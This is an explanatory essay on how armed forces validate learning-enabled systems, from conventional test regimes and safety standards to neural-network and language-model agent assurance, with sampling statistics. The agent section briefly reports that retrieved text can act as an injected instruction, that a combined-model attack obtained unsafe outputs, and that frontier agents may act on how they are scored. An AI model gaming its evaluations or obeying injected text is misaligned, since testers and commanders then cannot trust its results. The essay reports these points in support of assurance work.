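# Military confidence in learning-enabled systems: validation, evidence and operator trust

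## How armed forces decide that conventional equipment is fit to use

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out whether equipment does what its users need, and at what risk to them and to others. It is part of acquisition, the process that runs from the first statement of a need to delivery and support in the field. In the United States, the expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major weapon programmes, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress.

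The process grew up around equipment whose behaviour engineers specify in advance, build to a design, test and then hold fixed. Armed forces now also buy learning-enabled systems. In such a system at least one function that matters came out of training on data, and no programmer wrote it by hand. The same forces have to decide how much confidence such a system deserves, and on what evidence, knowing that its operators may use it against an enemy who is trying to make it fail. (The "confidence-building measures" that states negotiate with one another, such as advance notice of exercises, are a different thing.)

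### A drone that looks for armour

A small, unarmed reconnaissance drone, hypothetical here, flies a few kilometres ahead of an infantry company. Its camera sends video to an operator, a corporal with a tablet. An onboard neural network, a program produced by training, draws a box around anything it classes as an armoured vehicle. The corporal looks at each box, decides whether she agrees, and reports to the company commander, who may call for artillery.

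If the network misses a tank at the edge of a wood, the company may trust the empty screen, drive into the tank's field of fire and lose soldiers. A false alarm usually does less harm. It may take a few seconds of the corporal's attention or prompt a second pass that drains the battery. At worst, she agrees with the box and the shells hit a farmer in a combine harvester. Frequent false alarms also lead operators to ignore the boxes, including the correct ones.

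Most of the drone's software is conventional. Programmers wrote the code that flies it home when the battery runs low or the radio link fails, and the usual approval process works well for that code.

### From a user's need to a tested product

The process starts with a user need. Infantry units want the drone back, because losing it leaves them without a view ahead and gives the enemy something to study. Engineers turn this need into a checkable requirement: the drone shall turn for home as soon as its remaining charge falls to the amount needed for the return flight plus one fifth. They break this into smaller requirements for the software, which must estimate the return charge every second from distance and wind and compare it with the battery reading. They also settle on a design that specifies what each module does. Programmers then write code for each small requirement and record the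 links, or traces, in both directions, so that a reviewer can find the requirement behind any line of code and the tests for any requirement.

The argument that a conventional system is fit to use relies heavily on this progression from intent to detail, according to Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Low-level behaviour is easy to test, and the progression lets engineers relate the results to the behaviour of the whole system.

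Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in the conditions of use. Dstl expresses the difference as two questions: "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" A drone can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose it always turns for home with a fifth of its battery charge in reserve, as specified, but in extreme cold the battery loses a third of its charge on the way back. The drone runs out of power before it gets home because the specified reserve was too small for those conditions.

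The contractor and the government both carry out developmental testing before initial production or deployment, to find faults and check the system against its specification while engineers can still change the design. For the drone, this would include bench tests of the battery software and flights over a test range. In operational testing, typical users try the system in realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it works for its mission. Tired infantry corporals might fly the drone in the rain while somebody jams the radio. The government runs these trials before full-rate production, traditionally on the first small production batch. Live-fire testing measures the lethality and survivability of systems in combat configuration. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out the US rules for operational and live-fire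 testing.

Because operational testing comes late, any flaws it is the first to reveal are found after the design is fixed and production has begun. Programmes often blame these discoveries for their delays, but in GAO's view the tests mostly expose assumptions that were too optimistic from the start. GAO also thinks testers should be involved while a programme is still choosing its strategy. The Department of Defense agreed in full with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

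Once the drone has passed, its test results hold only for the version the testers flew. Configuration control keeps that version identifiable. Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain the reason for each part of configuration control in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study of the civil guidance for aircraft software. Every item needs an unambiguous label so that people can tell which code a test report describes. Problem reports keep faults from being forgotten after someone finds them. Engineers also have to preserve the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, because another version of it might produce slightly different instructions from the same source.

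The process allows for changes as long as somebody declares them. If the manufacturer switches to a lighter battery, engineers record the change, use the traces to find every requirement that depends on the battery, and repeat the tests for those requirements. Testing can therefore continue after acceptance, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes post-acceptance testing as a separate stage.

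### How a hazard becomes a risk level

Even when a system tests well, someone must decide whether its remaining dangers are tolerable. US programmes score those dangers under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning unintended death, injury, damage or environmental harm. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. Severity runs from Catastrophic (a death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more) down to Negligible (no lost working day and a loss under $100,000). Probability runs from Frequent to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and probability.

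| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose the drone's battery can fail in flight and drop the aircraft on a soldier. The mishap could kill, so its severity is Catastrophic. If the safety team judges the probability Remote, the risk is Serious. A second, independent battery might lower the probability to Improbable and the risk to Medium, the lowest rating a potentially fatal hazard can receive unless a redesign eliminates it. Engineers have to consider remedies in a fixed order: design changes, protective devices, warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training. The Department of Defense advises against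 relying on that last group alone for a Critical or Catastrophic hazard.

The wording leaves room for judgement. "Remote" means unlikely in the life of one drone, but a force that owns thousands can reasonably expect the mishap at some point. A team with no failure data has only these verbal descriptions to go on. The scheme also mainly covers accidents. If a network misses an enemy tank and the tank then opens fire, the enemy causes the harm, so the miss arguably belongs in operational testing more than in the hazard log. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a September 2023 amendment that first explicitly added civilian harm from military operations to the standard. The amendment was meant to make safety reviews of future weapons consider features such as a planned abort after launch.

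### Why software gets a different treatment

Engineers can estimate how often a bolt will fail from the record of other bolts, but the record of one piece of software is little help in predicting failures in another. Code fails when it meets an input that its programmers handled wrongly, and those mistakes differ from one piece of software to the next. The Department of Defense therefore judges software by the severity of the harm it could cause and by its control, meaning how far it can cause harm before a person or an independent safeguard steps in. Together, these give an index from 1 to 5, which determines how much safety work is required. At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 4, only safety tests are required.

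The return-home software steers an aircraft over people with nobody at the controls, so it is assigned index 1. If the programme omits any of the work required at that index, the gap counts as a High risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. The vehicle-marking network is harder to classify. An assessor might treat it as a source of information for critical decisions, backed by several independent safeguards. Because a wrong decision could kill, it would then be assigned index 2, which still requires an analysis of the design. The case for index 2 seems weak if the only safeguard is the corporal's glance at a small screen.

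Civil aviation has a parallel scheme, which military aircraft programmes often borrow. Under DO-178C, the guidance regulators use to approve civil aircraft software, developers assign software to one of five levels according to the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. Level E software has no objectives to meet. Level D has 26, C has 62, B has 69 and A, where failure could be catastrophic, has 71. Level A has only two more objectives than B, but somebody other than the author must check 30 items, compared with 18 at B and two at D.

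Testing also gets stricter with each level. For example, one line of the drone's code makes it turn for home if the battery is low or the link is lost. At Level C, the tests must run every statement, and one test with a low battery and a good link does that here. At Level B, they must also make each decision come out both true and false, which adds a test with a full battery and a good link. At Level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which requires a third test with a full battery and a lost link.

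Holloway and Graydon found that the guidance, though detailed, and its supporting documents seldom explain why a given set of objectives should be enough. They also found that the guidance depends on a separate safety process and sound system requirements, since software can meet all its own requirements and still fail at its job. Part of the confidence in conventional software therefore comes from engineering custom rather than a complete written argument.

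### The safety case and the people who sign

An assurance case organises a programme's traces, test reports and hazard scores into a structured set of claims, the evidence for them, and the argument that links the two. A safety case is an assurance case about safety, for a stated use in a stated environment. The top claim in the drone's safety case might be that it does not endanger friendly troops during daylight flights below 500 metres. Narrower claims support this one, such as that the return-home software works and that the battery does not fail in flight, and each has its own test reports. The case also lists assumptions, for instance that units use only the issued charger.

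Holloway and Graydon object to definitions of a safety case that include words such as "compelling", because a safety case can be bad and somebody has to read it critically. Dstl asks for evidence against the system as well as for it, and suspects that a team that found no evidence against it did not look hard enough.

Several people with different responsibilities sign off before the drone reaches a company. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance, and in established US practice accepts Medium and Low risks. The programme executive officer accepts Serious risks, and the service's acquisition executive accepts High risks. A representative of the users, at the same level as the person accepting the risk, must formally agree to every Serious or High acceptance. These steps must be completed before anyone is exposed to the hazard, so a dangerous test flight may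 need its own risk acceptance. On major programmes, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation approves the operational test plans, and a senior acquisition official decides on full production.

Commanders also have to sign off. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a US Air Force test centre, the commander must approve any High risk, and two higher-level safety offices must be told within five working days (Department of the Air Force, 2026). In the field, the commander who sends out the drone makes the final decision about whether it suits the mission, but has rarely seen the evidence first-hand.

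The American part of this arrangement is changing. GAO reports that in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense told the director's office to cut civilian staff and drop any function the law does not require. In November 2025 he ordered less test oversight and simpler test requirements across the department to get urgent equipment to units sooner.

### Functions learned from data

The boxes on the corporal's tablet come from software of another kind. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with, typically, millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Pixel values go in at one end. At the other end comes a score between 0 and 1 for each part of the image, where a high score stands for an armoured vehicle. With random weights the scores are worthless, so engineers collect training data, in this case images on which people have marked every armoured vehicle, and run the network on them.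 A formula called the loss, L, measures how far the scores lie from the marks. For each weight w, the training program works out how the loss would change if the weight changed a little, and moves the weight a small step (of size η) in the direction that lowers the loss:

w(new) = w − η · ∂L/∂w

After many thousands of such steps, the scores agree with most of the marks. Engineers then choose a threshold, say 0.6, and the tablet shows a box when a score is above it. A lower threshold means fewer missed vehicles but more false alarms, so the right setting depends on which error the company can better tolerate.

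Nobody writes down what a tank looks like. Dstl observes that the training data partly express the requirements, which is one reason learned behaviour strains the conventional chain. Engineers judge the result on test data, which are images they kept out of training. Dstl compares using the same images for both to giving a student the exam paper with the answers. The test images must still be related to the training images, or they would test the system on something it was not trained to do.

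A good score on test data supports use only in conditions like those of the test. A system's operating envelope, or operational design domain, is the declared set of conditions (place, weather, targets, enemy measures, communications) in which a force approves its use. For the drone, this might be summer farmland in daylight, with six named vehicle types and no smoke. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Snow or a camouflage net over a tank would cause such a shift.

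Learning-enabled systems differ in how much they change after testing. If engineers freeze the weights before fielding, every drone carries the same network, and configuration control works much as it does for code. A force may also retrain the network between missions, for example on recent footage of newly camouflaged vehicles. Each retraining can shift any of the weights, so somebody must decide how much of the earlier test evidence still applies. Some networks keep adjusting their weights during use, so two drones from the same batch may differ by the end of the day. An agent built on a language model uses a very large network that engineers first train to predict the next piece of a text. The software around the network lets its output trigger actions, such as searching past sightings or changing the drone's route. Even with frozen weights, the agent's behaviour depends on the instructions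 and documents it receives that day.

A system can be autonomous without using learning, and can use learning without being autonomous. The return-home function acts without the operator but involves no learning. The vehicle-marking network was built by training, yet it takes no action. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook covers military systems that act physically on their own, whether they use hand-written rules or learning. It excludes decision aids that only inform a person.

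### Confidence and trust

Confidence in the drone is warranted when evidence supports it, such as tests resembling the mission in which the network found 90 of 100 vehicles. The corporal's trust is an attitude, and it may come from other sources, such as a smooth demonstration, a friend's story, or one occasion when the system was right and she was wrong. Operators can therefore distrust a well-tested drone or trust a poor one.

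Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance in each situation justifies. If a network finds nine in ten vehicles in open fields but only half of those under trees, a corporal with calibrated trust lets it watch the fields and searches the edge of the wood herself. She can do that only if testers measured the two rates separately and someone told her the results.

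## Why the usual argument from design weakens when behaviour is learned

Testers can try the drone in only a few of the situations it will meet, so approving it always means extending their results to untested cases. The design of the return-home software justifies this because a single comparison between two numbers decides when the drone turns back. A few tests on either side of the turning point therefore support a claim about every flight. The vehicle-marking network has no such comparison to inspect. Finding 90 of 100 vehicles in a trial is evidence of how well it performs, but an engineer cannot tell from the design whether it will find the next one.

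### Requirements that stop short of the code

A reviewer can trace any line of the return-home code to a requirement, but she can't do the same for a weight in the network. Training gave each weight its value because that value helped to lower the loss over all the training images together. The same weight may help the network to recognise a tank, reject a tractor and ignore a shadow, so nobody can say what it is for. Testers can still check the high-level requirement (find nine in ten vehicles of six named types in daylight), but there are no intermediate steps connecting it to the network's arithmetic.

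*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, also places the break in the argument from design between requirements and implementation. A learned function's source code is in effect its training process and weights, and a requirements document specifies neither. An earlier aviation study, CoDANN II, described the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

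Like any deterministic program, a network with frozen weights normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, nevertheless attributed the difficulty to "inherently non-deterministic" technology in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024). The notice that replaced it, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), instead located the main differences in low-level requirements and their verification, which seems the better diagnosis. If testers show the drone's network the same photograph twice, they will get the same box twice, but they still have no rule an engineer could read that extends the result to the next photograph.

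Higher-level requirements are also hard to write. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems lists 13 challenges for testers, beginning with requirements. It gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything. Engineers may write that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, but these requirements contradict each other. They may list the objects to avoid, but no list can include everything that might enter the workspace. Or they may leave out the behaviour as untestable, which gives the designer little more than a broad aim.

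"Mark armoured vehicles" is similarly incomplete, because it leaves open whether a burnt-out hull or an inflatable decoy counts. The people who marked the training images settled such questions one image at a time, perhaps inconsistently, and the network learned from their answers. The Department calls components like this black boxes. The patterns a network uses depend on its training data as well as its design and code, so it can be impossible to evaluate its internal workings directly. A vision system that seems to recognise stop signs might be reacting to any patch of a certain red. The drone's network might rely on the churned mud that often surrounds tanks, and its scores would look the same until the images included a tank parked on a road.

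### Coverage of code and coverage of situations

The program that runs a neural network can meet civil aviation's coverage targets with very little testing, because it consists largely of a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. Any ordinary picture makes the program run all of those statements and take both outcomes of the check for negative numbers. One photograph of an empty field could therefore meet the statement and decision targets before anybody had shown the network a vehicle.

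Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, cite earlier findings that higher neuron coverage does not necessarily help testers find more faults. They prefer to measure coverage in terms related to a system's hazards, such as which objects, relations between objects and dangerous combinations of conditions the tests include.

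Coverage in that sense soon involves a very large number of combinations. The Department of Defense names ten weather factors, including sun angle and visibility, and eight terrain factors, including vegetation and snow. With only three settings for each, they combine in 3¹⁸ ways, or about 387 million. Bystanders, friendly units and enemy actions add more, and the Department estimates the total for an autonomous system at billions to trillions. A human pilot used to handle much of this variety by noticing the conditions and adjusting. When the system has to adjust instead, testers have to check that it does so correctly.

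Testers can only sample the system's behaviour. They can use statistics to work out how large a sample a given level of confidence requires, but not whether they drew the sample from the right conditions.

### Small changes with large effects

For conventional software, testers group the inputs that should produce the same behaviour, try one from each group, and add cases at the boundaries between groups. If a drone should turn back at 30% charge, they test it at 29%, 30% and 31%. Learned functions also have boundaries, but training sets them and no document records where they are.

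A rough calculation shows how near an edge can be. If the brightness of each pixel *i* changes by a small amount δᵢ, the network's score *s* changes by about

Δs ≈ Σᵢ (∂s/∂xᵢ) · δᵢ

Suppose an image has a million pixels, and the score moves by only 0.0001 when any one of them goes from black to white. Changing one pixel by 1/255 of that range, too little for the eye to notice, moves the score by less than a millionth. But if every pixel changes by that much in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by about 0.4. A tank that scored 0.8 now scores 0.4, below the threshold of 0.6, and its box disappears. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.0004.

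The figures are invented, but they show how a network can pass every test with random noise and still have a weakness that a determined enemy could find. An enemy on the ground cannot change individual pixels in the drone's images and would have to use paint, netting or decoys, which is much harder. The Department of Defense nonetheless counts manipulation through deliberately altered inputs among the risks of black-box components.

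### Different models from the same recipe

Training usually starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order, so two runs on the same data normally produce different networks. Suppose each network finds 90 of the same 100 test vehicles. They may miss the same ten, or each may miss ten that the other finds. In the second case they disagree on 20 vehicles, which a reader could not tell from a report that gives only 90% for both.

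Configuration control can handle this as long as engineers preserve the finished weights and not only the training recipe. Repairs are harder. When a programmer corrects a line of the return-home code, the traces show which tests to repeat. When the network misses tanks under camouflage nets, engineers add pictures of netted tanks and retrain, and the new network may do worse on tanks in tall grass. No trace links the added pictures to the tests on tall grass, so the cautious course is to repeat every test.

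Engineers can also make use of the variation. Dmitriev, Schumann and Bostanov (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, used two dissimilar networks to bring an airport-sign reader up to Level C of the civil guidance. If two networks each miss 10% of signs and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same sign only 1% of the time, but the second network adds little if glare on the lens defeats both. The pair's value therefore depends on how often the networks fail together, which needs separate evidence.

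### Components that pass and systems that fail

Integration has always produced surprises, which engineers contain with the help of interface specifications that define what one component will send and what the next must accept. For a learned component, part of that specification is usually missing.

Engineers might score the drone's network on sharp still images. In flight, the camera shakes, a power-saving mode lowers the resolution, and the box reaches the corporal's tablet half a second late. In that time, a vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels five metres. The camera, the radio and the network may each have passed their own tests, but unless somebody measured how blur affects the network, nobody knows how much shaking it can tolerate. Zheng and colleagues argue that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly. Failures often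 come from unsafe interactions, or from a series of decisions that each looked plausible. The Department of Defense adds that delay or noise in one part of an autonomous system can escalate through the rest.

### Change that nobody declares

Configuration control requires someone to declare each change, but a system that keeps learning in use changes without anyone declaring it. The Department of Defense calls this dynamic learning and says it is not yet widespread. It describes test results for such a system as only a "snapshot". In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, a change that may be barely perceptible until a mission crosses ploughed fields. A system can also lose skills it seldom uses, including those it needs in rare and important situations. In "catastrophic forgetting", new learning replaces nearly all of the original training.

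Freezing the weights prevents this, but the Department notes that a system able to adapt could have a significant advantage over one whose reactions stay predictable to the enemy. Freezing also does not prevent changes outside the system. Crews found ways to use the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for fixed targets such as buildings, against moving vehicles. A force may redirect an autonomous system in the same way, with no pilot on board to compensate. If the enemy repaints its tanks, the drone's test results will be out of date even though its configuration record is still accurate.

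### The British notice on AI in military aircraft

The Military Aviation Authority's notice of October 2025 gives guidance, but no new rules, on AI in safety-related systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The Authority treats AI as one more way of developing a system, for which applicants need enough evidence of the right type. It concedes that the gap in low-level requirements may create risks that are hard to quantify in a safety case. At present it cannot prescribe a way to resolve these risks without architectural mitigation, which means designing the surrounding system to limit the harm from a wrong output.

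For early applications, it advises developers to choose the most appropriate training method, such as learning from large, high-quality sets of labelled examples, and then keep the model fixed during integration and use, within a defined operating envelope. They can add safety monitors built by traditional methods to limit what the system does. Adaptive systems that perform safety functions would bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them. The Military Aviation Authority expects such systems to leave a shortfall in assurance in uncrewed aircraft that do not need full certification. Manual overrides, kill switches or limits on operations may have to make up that shortfall.

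When AI replaces or supplements software, human judgement or both, developers have to consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be enough to show that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent". This is sensible, since a network doesn't have to be perfect to improve on an imperfect approach. But an overall comparison could hide worse performance in important conditions. Suppose a trial includes 80 vehicles in the open and 20 under trees. A soldier finds 70 in the open and 15 under trees, for a total of 85. The network finds 78 and 10, for a total of 88. It finds more vehicles overall but fewer under trees, where an ambush is most likely. The notice prescribes no method of comparison, so the developer and the Authority would have to agree on one. The test also can't be applied to a function that nobody performed before, because there is no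 earlier performance to match.

The notice covers flight safety. The drone's vehicle-marking network does not steer the aircraft, so a failure to mark a tank is probably outside the notice's scope, even though it could kill more people than a crash. The Authority says only that its principles may be useful for other applications.

More detailed rules are slow to arrive. The 2024 notice promised assurance standards specific to aviation "in due course". In its programme of work for 2026/27, the Military Aviation Authority (2026) expected to produce advisory guidance on AI and autonomy rather than specific regulation. The 2025 notice refers developers to a civil standard that EUROCAE, a European industry body, is writing with an American one. EUROCAE lists the supporting information for that standard as a draft due in June 2027.

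### What agents do to established tests

The argument is weaker for agents built on language models than for image networks, and armed forces are already buying such agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and it promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined how much confidence current test methods can justify in such systems. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They then worked out what each method assumes about the system being tested, and identified eight assumptions in four groups.

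| Group | What established tests assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, so one test can stand for many | It devises sequences of actions that nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources, and text it retrieves can work as an instruction |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | New tools and further agents can join after approval |
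| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step shapes the next, and memory carries over between runs |
| Stability | Evidence holds until somebody declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of components remain a guide to the whole | Agents pass one another free text, with no fixed interface between them |
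| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Opacity, speed and delegation reduce both understanding and time |

Much of this happens because the behaviour being tested is no longer a single output for a single picture, as it was with the image network. An agent's behaviour is a trajectory, a chain of searches, decisions and actions in which each result feeds the next step. If an agent took each of 20 steps correctly 95% of the time, and the steps were independent, only 36% of its runs would be faultless. But an early mistake changes everything the agent sees afterwards, so the steps are not independent and even that calculation is unreliable. Testers have to run whole trajectories many times and measure how much they vary.

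Combining agents makes component tests even less informative. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker used two models together. Each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked separately, but the attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining them. Evaluations in 2026 also found evidence that frontier agents may act on how they are being scored. If they do, a good score is weaker evidence of how they will behave on a mission.

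One of the paper's scenarios shows how test evidence can stop being valid without anyone noticing. An agent maintains the shared picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group, and each new watch officer inherits that picture. The agent passes on its inferences and observations without marking which is which. Suppose that at three in the morning it inferred that a radar contact was a fishing boat. The officer who arrives at eight sees the contact labelled as a fishing boat and cannot tell that the label is an inference. The stored inference also affects what the agent does next, although it did not exist when testers examined the system. Current practice does not prompt a new test, because the software version has not changed. The navy could freeze the agent's memory to keep the evidence valid, but it would then lose the continuity between watches that it wanted the agent to provide.

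Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They think it could support narrower claims if the methods mature. A force might claim that an agent is fit for one role in one declared setting, such as proposing reconnaissance routes for a company within its own sector. It might also claim that reviewers can recognise an unsafe plan from the recorded steps even when the final answer looks fine, that software checks every high-consequence action against explicit rules before the agent carries it out, or that variation between runs stays within a measured range.

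Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and some of the tools for producing it are weak. For example, testers may let another language model grade the recorded steps. In one study the paper cites, the grader's false-positive rate rose by up to 90% when researchers rewrote an agent's reasoning but left its actions unchanged. Where no evidence is available, Richard and colleagues would give the remaining uncertainty a named owner and the existing evidence an expiry condition. A test result would then stop supporting a claim after a stated event, such as retraining, a new theatre, a new enemy tactic or the passing of a set time, and somebody would have to keep renewing the decision to field the agent.

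The paper has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It draws only on public documents, so classified programmes or informal practice may already fill some of the gaps. It infers the strain on each assumption from descriptions of agents and test methods, without any empirical tests. Its assessment of remedies leaves out supervisability because the evidence for it comes from experiments on people. It also excludes older forms of machine learning, so its findings do not automatically apply to the drone's image network. The eight assumptions are best read as a well-argued list of places where a test result might mislead, but how often results do mislead has not been measured.

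### Whether any of this is new

Large conventional programs are not tested exhaustively either. The Military Aviation Authority grants that testing AI in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible, "as with conventional complex" programmable equipment. The Department of Defense says that large hand-written algorithms can also be nearly impossible to analyse thoroughly, and that coverage problems are not unique to autonomous systems. Armed forces routinely accept aircraft, missiles and radios on incomplete evidence.

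The objection correctly shows that incomplete testing alone is not a reason to reject a network, but it does not replace the development evidence that the network lacks. In the same sentence, the Authority adds that such testing "is no substitute for appropriate development assurance", meaning the disciplined process of turning intent into design and then code. Partial testing of conventional software can persuade a careful reader because that process supports it. Much of the process is missing for a learned function, so confidence in the function depends far more on partial testing.

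How much this matters depends on how serious a failure would be. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) found that a learned function can meet the objectives of Level D, which do not include measuring how much of the code the tests ran. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report that machine learning has proved compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C for some applications, but that standard methods are insufficient above that level.

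Their own work at the German Aerospace Center shows that a neural network can sometimes meet a very strict standard. A collision-avoidance system can look up the right manoeuvre for each combination of positions and headings in a table computed in advance, but such tables are too big for current aircraft computers. Christensen and colleagues trained small networks to imitate the tables of two simplified systems, compared the networks with every entry, and stored the entries they got wrong in a separate list that the system consults first. The best designs reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the list corrected the rest. The check covers every point in the table but not the continuous space between them. It was possible because the correct behaviour was fully specified before training began. No such table exists for pictures of tanks, and even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels can take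 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms.

Several differences between learned and conventional functions are therefore matters of degree. Hand-written programs also have too many possible inputs to test, contain code that no single person understands, and behave in ways their developers did not expect when the parts are combined. Learned functions are usually worse in all these respects, but more testing and simpler designs help with both kinds of function. Variation between training runs is also a matter of degree, provided that the force keeps one set of weights and treats every retrained network as a new product.

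Other differences are of kind. When a function has no specification beyond its examples, engineers have no low-level requirement to trace, no document that shows where behaviour changes sharply, and no reason to think that a test which runs all the code has exercised all the behaviour. More effort on the old methods will not fix this, because those methods relied on a written design. Undeclared change is also a difference of kind, but it affects only systems that learn or accumulate memory in service. Conventional systems store data too, but their designers specify what the data may alter. A force that freezes the drone's network and gives it no memory avoids undeclared change, but can still discover the network's behaviour mainly by sampling.

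## How many tests a given level of confidence requires

If engineers can learn a network's behaviour mainly by sampling it, someone has to decide how many samples are enough. The basic calculation is the same for learned and conventional functions, and is easiest to follow for a function that should hardly ever fail, such as the drone's return home.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the drone has a fixed probability p of getting lost on any one flight. It completes one flight without getting lost with probability 1 − p, and n independent flights with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the drone has a 37% chance of completing 100 flights without getting lost. A hundred flights without a loss are therefore weak evidence that p is below 1%.

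Testers choose a confidence level C, often 95%. They then fly enough trials that a drone with failure probability p would have a chance of no more than 1 − C of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives the number of clean trials:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C at 95% and p at 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the testers need 299 clean flights. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n ≈ 3/p at 95% confidence. To allow for one failure, testers add the probability of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side of the first inequality and solve again for n.

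| Claim at 95% confidence | Failures allowed | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 10% of the time | 0 | 29 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 0 | 299 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 1 | 473 |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 0 | 2,995 |
| Fails less than once in a million hours | 0 | About 3 million hours |

"95% confidence" that the drone gets lost on fewer than 1% of flights means that a drone with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%. Calculating that probability requires starting from an opinion about the drone formed before the test.

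Good equipment also often fails under this rule. A drone that gets lost on 0.5% of flights is twice as good as the claim requires, but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 flights without getting lost. Under the plan that allows one failure in 473 flights, its chance of passing rises to 32%. To pass the 299-flight test about three times in four, the drone has to be roughly ten times as good as the claim requires.

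The vehicle-marking network makes mistakes regularly, so testers have to estimate how often. If it finds 90 of 100 vehicles, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about one in six. To say with the same confidence that it finds at least nine in ten, they would need it to miss no more than four of the 100.

### Where testing alone runs out

Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this demand is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that rate would require three billion hours without a failure.

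In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked through the consequences in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

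Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could predict a program's reliability from how it improves as they repair faults. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure on each input dropped from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Testing would take far less time for a system that acts rarely and is quick to test. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time would be 16 days. This exception does not cover flight-control programs, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

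Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by another route. They assumed an observer with no prior opinion about the software, who has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For that observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. The same formula gives a 95% chance of getting through the next 50 hours. An army that needs confidence in a drone for one week's operations can get it from far less testing than an airline needs to be confident in a fleet for its whole life.

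Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects a crew from the enemy also introduces faults. If a company can accept losing one cheap drone in every hundred flights, 299 flights is a feasible test. Testing becomes difficult again when the failure is a strike on friendly troops.

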